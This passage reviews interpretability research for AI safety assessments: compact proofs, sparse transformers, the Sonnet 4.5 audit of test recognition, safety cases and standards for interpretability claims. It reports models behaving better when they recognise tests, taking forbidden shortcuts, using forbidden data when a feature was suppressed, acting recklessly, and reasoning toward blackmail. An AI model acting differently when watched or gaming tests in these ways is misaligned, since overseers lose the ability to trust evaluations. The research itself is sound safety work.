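For proofs of similar length, the bounds tended to be tighter in networks whose attention matched the explanation more closely. This is good evidence that the method measures what it should.

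The shortest proofs gave weak bounds because of small errors that the explanation didn't cover. For example, if 100 leftover terms each shift a score by 0.01 in a random direction, the total shift is typically about 0.1, but a proof that doesn't account for the directions has to allow for a shift of 1. The problem grows when errors pass through several steps. Gross and colleagues approximated three of the matrices behind the attention pattern, each with a small error, and the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the real one. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out, and suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens. Such estimates might be enough to judge an explanation, but they wouldn't provide the guarantee that makes proofs attractive for safety.

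Yip and colleagues had the same trouble with modular addition. Their integral was off by 3–5% when they checked every input, but without checking every input they could prove only that the error was at most 48–70%.

### Settling disputes, and reaching larger models

Proofs can also help choose between rival explanations. Two research teams had disagreed about how small networks learn to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as reorderings of five objects. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed and used it to prove lower bounds on accuracy. Their proof ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their networks. They couldn't get a useful bound from either earlier explanation. This favours the new account, but a weak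 bound may be due to a flaw in the explanation or to the way the proof uses it. The same uncertainty applies to the 55% of networks without the 95% guarantee.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a general test of whether an explanation is accurate and simple. So far, researchers have had to write these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the main obstacle to using them on larger models. The latter paper suggests deriving them from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE whose features are shared across layers. Automation could make the proofs easier to write, but they will still be long if the noise has no short explanation.

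Other recent work makes more progress by proving narrower claims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses automatic solvers to check whether a simple program exactly describes a circuit on a stated set of inputs, or to find an input where it doesn't. In some cases it replaces the circuit's attention mechanism with the program. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works with pretrained transformers and proves that a mechanism found on one input also holds for all sufficiently small changes to that input. In a two-head example, the head that scored lower on a standard measure of importance was the one the network needed when its input changed slightly. Such a guarantee is valuable for a presence claim, but it doesn't cover a backdoor whose trigger lies outside that range of small changes.

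### Training networks to be simple

Researchers can also train a network to be easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this by setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was not zero. They trained the models to predict Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to end a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark.

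For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could keep the loss below a set level while every other part of the network was held at its average value over the training data. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuits were sufficient for the tasks by this test, and they were also necessary, because removing them from the full model badly damaged its performance.

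The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it selects the matching closing mark. These components have 41 connections, so even in this simple case most of them serve some other purpose or none.

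Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. As with the repeated name in GPT-2, a successful prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence than a good score on the old ones. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that researchers can explain a substantial share of the remaining weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

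Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect anyone to train a leading model this way. They also regard mean ablation as an imperfect test of whether a circuit is faithful.

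### How close this comes to an absence claim

A proof comes closer to supporting an absence claim than any other evidence discussed so far, because it covers every input in its domain, including those nobody has tried. An auditor with a proof covering both 2023 and 2024 could not miss a backdoor triggered by 2024, as the earlier auditor could by testing only prompts dated 2023.

A bound on accuracy still does not rule out a backdoor. Proving 95.3% accuracy on 16.8 million inputs leaves room for nearly 800,000 errors, and one is enough for a backdoor. A researcher would have to prove that the harmful output never occurs. Gross and colleagues' method allows this in principle, because it can bound any precisely defined score. The largest of four numbers is easy to define, but nobody has a comparable definition of deception or insecure code.

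These proofs are also far from feasible for deployed language models. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 6 million trillion different four-token prompts, and a deployed model has many layers in which unexplained errors can build up. The networks with compact proofs of accuracy have one layer and do a single mathematical task.

As a compromise, Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model to imitate a leading model only on important behaviour such as deception or refusal. They have tried an early version with a four-layer model, using trained maps called *bridges* to translate activations between it and a sparse copy. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back, the original model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second experiment, on whether a line of code should end with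 a colon. To support an absence claim, a developer would also have to show that the sparse copy reproduces whatever the original does on rare inputs, where the copy has had the least training.

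## Interpretability evidence in frontier model safety assessments

When a developer releases a leading language model, it publishes a *system card*, a long report on how it tested the model and what it found. The developer relies on tests because nobody can prove much about such a model or draw its full circuit diagram. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the company's first to include tests from mechanistic interpretability. As far as Anthropic knew, nobody had previously audited a leading model's internals before release.

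The audit came to focus on whether the model behaved well because it recognised tests. As training progressed, Sonnet 4.5 said more and more often that it was being tested, and models that say this rarely go on to do anything harmful. Excluding those runs solves the problem only if the model always mentions its suspicion. According to Fortune (2025), outside testers at Apollo Research also could not rule out that test recognition partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

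### Features that grew during training

Anthropic's researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot of the model saved partway through its later training. They used the SAE to compare an early snapshot with the final model and ranked the features whose average activation had risen most. Their main test set was 100 "honeypots", invented situations in which the model works as an agent and has a motive and an opportunity for misconduct, such as deleting evidence against itself.

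A feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" rose more than any other on the honeypots, and also on a set of tests for research sabotage. On the honeypots, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested cannot explain the rise there. Features for machine-generated text, for fiction, and for AI safety and the online communities that discuss it were in the top ten on at least one set of tests for misconduct. Activations hardly changed on ordinary documents, and the changes on ordinary chat questions were mostly in formatting features.

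The labels warrant more caution than the measurements. The researchers replaced the automatic labels for these features with their own, and the same rankings included features for word fragments and for colons in data files. Anyone who picks the meaningful entries from such a list may find what they expected.

A second method didn't depend on labels. At each step of writing, the researchers took the final model's scores for the next token and exaggerated their difference from an older model's scores:

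$$s_{\text{amplified}} = s_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}}).$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the amplified model described the honeypots as tests more often than Sonnet 4.5 did, and often earlier in its answer. The comparison uses output scores rather than internal activations, but it suggests that a tendency to recognise tests was present even in some runs where Sonnet 4.5 didn't mention being tested.

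### Suppressing the signals

Anthropic's researchers tested whether this recognition affected behaviour by subtracting 14 directions, one at a time, at every token. Ten were SAE features, including the four above. The other four were differences between the model's activations on paired prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional".

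| Test | Unaltered model mentions a test | Unaltered model misbehaves | Model misbehaves with a direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 research-sabotage prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random SAE features, using edits of the same size as for the chosen features. This reduced mentions of tests by less and produced no misconduct, so it is unlikely that just any edit of this size would have had the same effects. However, the control doesn't cover the four directions from paired prompts, whose sizes varied.

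The researchers repeated the experiment in longer audits, in which another AI system set up a scenario and kept it going over many turns. Several directions again increased bad behaviour, and the strongest effects were well outside the range of the random features. In one audit, the model had access to user data marked "Do Not Use". The unaltered model left the data alone, but when the researchers suppressed the "fake or suspicious content" feature, the model trained on the data while writing that this violated the policy. In most of the misconduct in these audits, the model went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios rather than pursuing a goal of its own.

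Anthropic concluded that test recognition explained some, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models, because no direction it suppressed made the model behave worse than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1. The honeypot comparison is close, because Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of prompts, and a difference between 9 and 11 prompts out of 100 could easily be chance. The research-sabotage result is much firmer, since Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time in that test. In both cases, the researchers tested only the directions they thought of, so suppressing others might produce worse behavior.

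### Which conditions the evidence meets

The central safety claim, a presence claim, is that Sonnet 4.5 represents test scenarios as artificial and that this representation makes the model behave better even when it doesn't mention a test. Craver and colleagues' four conditions for matched interlevel experiments show how far the evidence supports this claim.

Some of the directions meet the inhibition condition on two of the three test sets and in the audits. Anthropic reported no stimulation experiment, but it could have run one on the earlier snapshot, which sometimes misbehaved on the honeypots without any editing. Adding a direction to that snapshot should have made it behave better.

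The recordings give some support. The researchers took ten responses to each honeypot from the earlier snapshot, because the final model produced too few runs that didn't mention a test. Among the runs that didn't mention one, activity in the four features predicted misconduct better than chance, but only weakly. Activations from the prompt alone predicted it even less well. So these features can explain only a small part of why the model behaved well on some runs and badly on others.

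Matching is the least secure of the four. The researchers adjusted the strength of the edits by hand to get the largest effects they could while keeping the text coherent. They scaled the SAE directions to the overall size of the residual stream, not to the range in which each feature normally varies. They also subtracted each direction at every token, including tokens where the feature may have been inactive, so the edit did more than switch the feature off.

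The meaning of the directions is also uncertain. The "fake or suspicious content" feature makes the model more likely to write "fraud" and "suspicious". Many honeypots involve fraud, and a model that is less likely to recognize fraud might take part whether or not it suspects a test. Anthropic considered the broader objection that the directions might mix test recognition with good conduct. It judged this unlikely because the paired prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour and the features don't seem to encode it. The audit with the forbidden data also counts against the objection, since the altered model plainly recognized that it was breaking a rule. A direct check would be to suppress the same directions on records of real work that show no sign of being a test. If misconduct rose just as much there, the edits would be doing something other than suppressing test recognition.

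In the card, Anthropic also reports finding no evidence of sophisticated strategic deception, and no features for deception or secrecy among those that had changed over training, but adds that the experiments were "far from airtight". The evidence that the model lacks such deception is very thin, because a deception feature that was already strong in the early snapshot wouldn't appear on a list of features that grew, and a rare one might be missing from the SAE altogether. The strength of this evidence also depends on how often the search detects planted deception.

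### From an experiment to a score

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also experimented with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and with attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on a given prompt. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This is also a presence claim, and "aware" is a strong word, because an active feature for wrongdoing might show only that the model had represented the topic.

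The newest Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic assessed test recognition for this release. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readouts connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

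This is again a claim about presence, and it also gives a frequency. It covers far more transcripts than anyone could study by hand, but the evidence cheema describes meets at most the recording condition, because it includes no experiment that changes a readout to see whether the choice changes. The percentage also depends on the pipeline's error rates. A rise from 36% to 43% could mean that the model is more aware of tests, or that the investigator has become better at finding signs of awareness or more likely to report them.

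cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how test recognition changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either direction or size. The experiments on Sonnet 4.5 had at least attempted this.

An outside test, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly reduce cheating. In one environment designed to tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. For Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from a single environment. They also show only how models behave when told about the test. Finding out how often a model suspects a test unprompted, without mentioning it, still requires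 examining the model's internals.

Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* contrasts two findings. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that reasoning about being evaluated made a model take fewer covert actions. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers later found that Gemini did not reliably behave better when it recognised a scenario as artificial. When it took the scenario for a puzzle or a hacking exercise, it acted unethically more often, in one case reasoning that blackmail was the intended solution. A high awareness score could therefore mean that tests make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

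### Where internal evidence fits in a safety case

Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power justify their systems with a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to AI. A safety case consists of claims, which are statements that are either true or false; evidence, which is data or test results; and arguments, which explain why the evidence supports the claims.

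Anthropic did not present its findings about Sonnet 4.5 in this form, but they fit it easily:

- *Claim:* Sonnet 4.5 behaves no worse in real use than the models before it.
- *Argument:* Tests might hide bad behaviour because the model recognises them. If so, suppressing the recognition should bring the behaviour out.
- *Evidence:* With recognition suppressed, the model misbehaved no more often than Claude Sonnet 4.

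The weak points are mostly in the argument, which assumes that the edits removed most of the recognition, that the scenarios resemble real use, and that matching earlier models is safe enough. On the last point, Lee and colleagues observe that AI developers often infer safety by comparison with a baseline that nobody formally certified. They also warn that models keep changing after the assessment. The earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, for example, reacted much more strongly to the same edits, and in some cases misbehaved more than Sonnet 4 did. A developer therefore can't carry internal evidence over from one version to the next without repeating at least some of the experiments.

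Lee and colleagues list seven families of evidence, including mechanistic evidence, test results, expert judgement and data from use. Mechanistic evidence seems most useful for testing the safety argument rather than directly supporting its claim. A safety case built on behavioural tests needs some reason to believe that good behaviour will continue outside them, and experiments like those on Sonnet 4.5 can show where that reason is weak. These experiments bear much less directly on a broad conclusion, such as the one in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low.

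Developers may also start to treat a number such as 43% as a target. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviews 373 studies of how AI evaluations fail and recommends validating internal indicators before using them as safety metrics. It starts from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. If a developer trained a model until its awareness score fell, the model might have stopped recognising tests, or it might still recognise them in a form that the tools don't detect.

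Safety cases also need readers who understand them. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that a well-written safety case is no longer good evidence that anyone understands it, because developers work under time pressure and AI systems can now produce coherent-looking documents that no human has thought through. Barrett and colleagues propose that whoever approves a system should sign a statement of what they understand about it, what they don't, and whether the gaps matter. Assessors would check whether this person can explain, challenge and revise the safety argument, and use it to reason and make predictions.

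The proposal also allows what the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are true enough for the purpose at hand. One example is the feature label "fake or suspicious content", which was true enough to help Anthropic choose a feature to test but may not be true enough to predict how the model will behave when it encounters real fraud. Barrett and colleagues worked through their method for an imaginary robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent and has to consider whether the agent might scheme against it. They revised the safety argument as a result, but they do not yet know whether they can use their checks to distinguish people who understand the argument from people who have memorised it.

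### What interpretability should aim for

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether the field should be doing work like the Sonnet 4.5 audit. In their survey, Barez and colleagues distinguish six research orientations, two of which are central to this disagreement. Pragmatic researchers choose safety problems and measure their progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for those problems. Ambitious researchers want a complete mechanistic understanding of networks.

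In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, and his colleagues argue for a pragmatic approach. They no longer aim to reverse-engineer networks completely. They prefer to start from a problem that matters for safety, try the simplest method that might work, and check the result on a task with a clear measure of success. One of their examples is suppressing test recognition in Sonnet 4.5. Using such a check, the team had earlier found that probes built on SAE features did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent, even though the SAEs had good reconstruction scores.

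A proxy task may not resemble the real problem. A method that finds planted goals may miss ones that arise naturally, and nobody has a confirmed case of a scheming model to test it on. Nanda's side can reply that ambitious research also relies on proxies. Faithfulness scores and label scores are stand-ins for understanding, and circuits and SAEs can score well on them for the wrong reasons. Researchers can at least see such failures when a task has a known answer.

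Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse models, replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that understanding is most useful when two explanations of a model, such as honesty and scheming, predict the same behaviour. He also expects real understanding to carry over to future models better than methods tuned to present ones. The Sonnet 4.5 audit supports his first point. Anthropic's researchers showed that suppressing certain directions led to misconduct, but wrote that they did not yet understand the mechanism. They suggested that recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. A model that behaved well to fool its testers might react similarly to the same edits, so researchers would need to find a circuit, or something like one, to tell the two explanations apart.

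Cost is the main difficulty for Gao's programme, because his team's sparse models are far more expensive to train and run than ordinary ones, and developers release new models every few months. His best answer is that researchers can measure progress by how small a circuit can be while still doing its task, and that measure has been improving. But a developer can't use this progress to decide what to do about a model due for release next month.

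Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott reject the bottom-up approach in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that a large network is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, and that nobody should expect to compress it into an account a person can follow. They cite a series of methods that raised high hopes and then disappointed. They would rather study networks from the top down, by finding and controlling patterns across many neurons that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

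Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection is a serious one for any plan to certify a model by listing all its parts, and later evidence on SAEs has mostly strengthened it. It has less force against narrower aims. A researcher who wants to know whether a model uses information about being tested can test for that one dependency without compressing the whole network. The top-down approach also needs mechanistic evidence. The paired-prompt directions in the Sonnet 4.5 audit are top-down in this sense, and they raise the same questions about edit size, controls and content as the SAE features do. Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), which appeared shortly before Hendrycks and Hiscott's article, defends a modest aim. Nanda accepts that interpretability won't provide high confidence that a model is safe, but argues that no other method will either, so an imperfect check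 that fails in different ways from behavioural tests is worth having.

None of the three positions has much direct evidence about safety. In a survey published in November 2026, Barez and colleagues took as their central question whether understanding how models work makes them safer, and found this largely untested. They consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that behavioural methods miss, and they warn that a partial or mistaken understanding could create false confidence. The closest test so far may be AuditBench, where white-box tools helped an auditing agent on only one of four kinds of model. A more direct test would give two groups of reviewers the same models, some with planted faults, and give only one group the internal evidence. It would then measure whether that group approved fewer of the faulty models without rejecting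 more of the sound ones.

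## Published standards for interpretability claims

Reviewers have no agreed way to decide when an interpretability finding is strong enough to rely on. Researchers have proposed several standards ranging from experiments on the model to rules about how authors should word their claims. A useful standard should at least catch mistakes researchers have already documented, such as a patch that changes the output through a direction the model doesn't normally use, or a "circuit" made of components the model needs for every task.

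### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed *causal scrubbing* as a single test for any explanation of a network. The researcher first writes down which properties of the input each component responds to. The researcher then replaces each component's activation with its activation on a random input that shares those properties with the original, and measures how much of the behaviour remains. If the explanation is right, the swaps change only properties the components don't respond to, so the behaviour should stay much the same.

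Suppose a researcher claims that one component of a chat model responds only to whether a request is harmful. To test this, the researcher can give the model a request about bombs and replace the component's output with its output on a request about poison. The model should still refuse if the claim is correct. If the component instead detects words on a fixed list, and "poison" isn't on it, the model may stop refusing, and the claim fails the test. But the incorrect claim passes if every harmful request in the test set contains a word on the list.

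The test can be much stricter than a faithfulness score. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes a researcher who used the test to recheck the circuit for the sentences about Mary and John. The circuit recovered only a fraction of the model's margin, less than expected from its original faithfulness score, although the researcher was unsure how to interpret the numbers.

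The main weakness of causal scrubbing is that an explanation can pass by including too much. If a component is supposed to respond to every detail of the input, the only equivalent input is the input itself, so the swaps change nothing and the score is perfect. A less extreme explanation might include both a request's harmfulness and its language, when the component responds only to harmfulness. Every swap would be between requests in the same language, so the test would not show that language is irrelevant. Passing therefore suggests that the explanation leaves out little that matters on the tested inputs, but not that everything in it matters. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel if the researcher reports only an average.

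### Matching the wording to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues use the ladder of causal questions to decide how strongly authors may word a claim. For refusal, they draw the lines as follows:

| Evidence | Wording it supports | Wording it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Association: a probe predicts refusal from a layer | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention: changing activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks |
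| Counterfactual: on one prompt where the model complied, a certain change would have made it refuse | The change would have caused refusal in this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

In their pilot study, 53.5% of claims used wording from a higher level than the method behind them, and 12.4% were two levels too high. These figures are rough, partly because language models did the labelling and treated "may encode" the same as "encodes". Seven models also agreed less about the wording than the researchers had required in advance. When the main annotator, Claude Opus 4.5, repeated the work with a fixed prompt, the 53.5% figure fell to 41.9%.

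Overstated wording also doesn't mean a finding is wrong. One paper in the sample described "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm, which was more than its method alone could establish, but several groups have replicated its results. A bad experiment can also be described accurately. In the case Makelov and colleagues described, an author could truthfully write that swapping the direction changed the answer, even though the network doesn't use that direction in ordinary runs. Joshi and colleagues therefore also want authors to state which rival explanations the evidence doesn't rule out. Identifiability results address this question.

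Their treatment of causal scrubbing seems inconsistent. They put interchange interventions on the middle level because these test a pattern across many pairs of inputs, rather than what would have happened on one particular run. Causal scrubbing also tests a pattern across many swaps, so by the same reasoning it belongs on the middle level, but they put it on the highest.

### Stating the assumptions

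Economists who claim that one thing causes another usually have to state the assumptions that make the conclusion follow. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want interpretability researchers to do the same. They ask authors to:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
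3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, measure how much the conclusion depends on it, or state what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed.

One assumption Lin and Liu list for patching is that the patch doesn't activate a normally dormant pathway. Having to defend this assumption would have given researchers a reason to check, before publishing, for the problem Makelov and colleagues identified. However, the fourth requirement lets authors name the finding that would refute the assumption without running the experiment, so an illusory result could still meet the standard. Lin and Liu recognise the danger of boilerplate and ask reviewers to watch for it. Authors can also avoid the requirements by describing their results in non-causal language.

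Lin and Liu audited published papers to show that the problem is common. In the first audit, one coder assessed ten hand-picked papers. None had a section dedicated to assumptions, though six discussed some of them. The coder judged that eight fully or partly treated a score such as faithfulness as if it established the causal claim. In the second audit, two coders assessed 30 papers and also found no dedicated section. But they read only abstracts and details such as titles and venues, where no such section could appear, so this result adds almost nothing to the first. The two coders also agreed only weakly about which papers disclosed assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

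Some of Lin and Liu's descriptions of earlier work don't match the originals. They write that Wang and colleagues patched ten attention heads, but the circuit has 26. They criticise the same study for not addressing Makelov and colleagues' concern, which was published a year later. They also record the study as containing no test that could count against its claim, but its worst-case search directly tested whether the circuit is complete, which is one of the assumptions on Lin and Liu's own list, and the circuit did badly. They describe Makelov and colleagues' problem as a second direction, at right angles to the first, that had the same effect, but the original problem was a single direction that combined an unused part with a dormant one. These errors don't refute Lin and Liu's proposal, but the audit is weaker evidence for it than the counts suggest.

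### A worked audit

Lan and colleagues want researchers to develop standards on a public platform that collects criticisms, replications and negative results. They illustrate the kind of audit this could support with an imaginary medical model that reads short patient descriptions and labels possible heart attacks as urgent. In the example, a study has used patching to identify the components responsible for that label.

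The auditors define the behaviour and collect the model, code and random seeds. They read the prompts and check that replacing key symptoms with realistic alternatives lowers accuracy but leaves the text reading naturally. They retrace the search from whole layers down to heads and token positions, record the model's results with and without patching, and reproduce the main plots with new seeds. They find no problems in these steps, but they do find one in how the study measured success.

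The study used only the probability of the label "urgent". The auditors instead compare the scores of the two labels, whose difference depends on the ratio of their probabilities:

$$z(\text{urgent}) - z(\text{non-urgent}) = \ln \frac{P(\text{urgent})}{P(\text{non-urgent})} .$$

Suppose the model gives "urgent" and "non-urgent" 20% each before a patch, with the other 60% on other words. After the patch, it gives them 40% and 50%. The probability of "urgent" has doubled, but the logit difference has fallen from 0 to −0.22, so the model now favours the wrong label. In the imaginary study, several components that had seemed important turn out to have little or negative effect on the logit difference. The auditors reject the central claim and ask for the study to be repeated with a better measure.

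Lan and colleagues invented the case, so it shows what an audit could catch but not how often real audits would catch it. The audit also includes no matched null and no search for rival circuits, though their wider guidelines cover random models, repeated training runs and tests on networks with planted mechanisms.

They also offer a ten-item checklist for claims to have found a minimal circuit. A language model reads a study's explanation and marks which items the explanation gives evidence for, such as sufficiency, necessity and a null baseline. A toy explanation of the circuit for Mary and John passed eight items. It failed the other two because it didn't mention repeating the search from different random starts, or trying the alternatives when several components were equally good candidates for removal. These objections are sensible because repeated searches often return different circuits.

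But the language model grades the write-up, so a weak experiment can earn the same mark as a strong one. For example, a comparison with random circuits of equal size would count as a null baseline, even though it is a weak test of specificity. Eftekharizadeh's matched controls are a stricter test. Lan and colleagues themselves warn against treating any checklist as proof of correctness.

### Scoring explanations by their virtues

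Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* addresses how to choose between two explanations that both seem to work. It draws on four philosophical traditions to list virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. The Bayesian tradition values explanations that make the observations probable. Thomas Kuhn's list includes consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness (success with new observations). David Deutsch holds that a good explanation is hard to vary, and the nomological tradition values general laws.

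The choice of explanatory virtue can change which sparse autoencoder (SAE) is judged to explain an activation better. One kind of simplicity counts the entities in an explanation, while another measures its length in bits. Suppose one SAE describes an activation with 12 elements from a dictionary of 4,096, and another uses 10 from a dictionary of 131,072. The second uses fewer elements, but its description is longer. Naming one element takes 12 bits in the smaller dictionary and 17 in the larger, so the first description needs 144 bits and the second 170, not counting the bits needed to record how strongly each element is active. Measuring length therefore discourages researchers from enlarging the dictionary without good reason, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that it also reduces unwanted feature splitting.

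To define *hard to vary*, they subtract an explanation's complexity $k(E)$ from the log of the probability it gives to the observed data:

$$hv(E) = \log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E).$$

An explanation is hard to vary if every small change to it lowers this score. SAE explanations of a model's output can be easy to vary, because some active elements have little effect on that output and a researcher could alter them and barely lower the score. SAEs also do badly on lawfulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare listing a model's features to naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved or interact.

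The scoring is less objective than the formulas make it look. Nobody knows how to calculate the probability of a model's behaviour given an explanation such as "this element represents fraud", and the published ratings are the researchers' own judgements. An SAE trained on a random network could also score well on several virtues, because its labels can be accurate, simple and testable. However, the framework requires a full mechanistic explanation to trace causes, which SAE labels alone don't do.

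*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates interpretability methods on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability. None of the four families of methods it considers, which include SAEs and probing, meets all three criteria. Ratings like these help a researcher choose a method, but a reviewer still has to judge each claim, because a method that often misleads can sometimes produce a correct finding.

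### From principles to measurements

Barez and colleagues regard the last two proposals as largely conceptual and suggest measurements instead. They want researchers to report whether importance scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, whether it survives changes of seed and wording, whether the components are causally responsible, and whether people can use the explanation. The causal tests include a comparison with random components of matched size and a score for specificity. If $s(S,B)$ is the effect on behaviour $B$ of intervening on components $S$, and $\mathcal{B}$ contains $B$ and some control behaviours, then

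$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|s(S,B)|}{\sum_{B' \in \mathcal{B}} |s(S,B')|} .$$

This would have flagged the circuits that Li and Subramani found, whose removal reduced performance on six tasks about equally. Such a circuit would score about 1/6, compared with 1 for a circuit that affects only its own task. The score depends on the control tasks, so a researcher who leaves out tasks that share components with the one being studied will get a score that is too high.

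The necessity score, which is the share of performance lost when a component is removed, can wrongly fail a real part of the mechanism. The three name movers in the circuit for Mary and John would together score only 0.05 because they have backups. The recommended swapping test could also wrongly pass the illusory direction described by Makelov and colleagues. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that any pass marks may be arbitrary, and that running every test may take too many resources for large studies.

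The October survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) addresses the illusory direction more directly. It sets different requirements for descriptions, predictions, control and mechanisms. A claim about a mechanism must concern the computation that the unmodified model uses, so a successful edit is not enough to support it.

### Five questions for each standard

| Standard | Is the part used? | Is its activity natural? | Is there a matched null? | Were rivals sought? | Does the result hold on new inputs? |
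|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal scrubbing | Tested by swaps | Partly: values come from real inputs, but their combinations may be unnatural | No | No | Only if the researcher adds them |
| Joshi and colleagues | Claims of use need an intervention | No test | No | Authors state which rivals remain | Authors state when it should |
| Lin and Liu | Authors defend their assumptions | Only as a stated assumption | No | Only as a stated assumption | No |
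| Lan and colleagues | Yes | They check the prompts | Yes, but a weak null can count | Partly, through seeds and ties | Yes |
| *Evaluating Explanations* | Yes, for a full explanation | No | No | It compares rivals that someone has already found | Yes, as fruitfulness |
| Barez and colleagues | Tests of necessity and sufficiency | No | Random components of matched size | Partly, through repeated runs | Rewordings and held-out inputs |
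| *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* | Yes, for mechanisms | Required in principle | Matched baselines for prediction and control | Partly, through neighbouring features | Yes |

The biggest gap concerns the second question. None of these standards specifies how close an edited activation must come to those in ordinary runs, or how to check that it forms a natural combination with the others. Craver and colleagues' matching condition requires this, and researchers could measure it by reporting where each edited activation falls within its normal range. The standards also don't specify how thoroughly to search for rivals. Repeating a search with new seeds helps, but a search that penalises the reuse of old connections, like Chen and colleagues' search, would be a stricter test.

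The standards also have a gap around negative results, because they mostly cover claims to have found something. Lan and colleagues say a method should recover planted mechanisms before anyone applies it to unfamiliar models, but they don't specify what detection or false-alarm rate it must meet. None of the proposals requires a developer who claims to have removed a behaviour to train the model further and check whether the behaviour returns.

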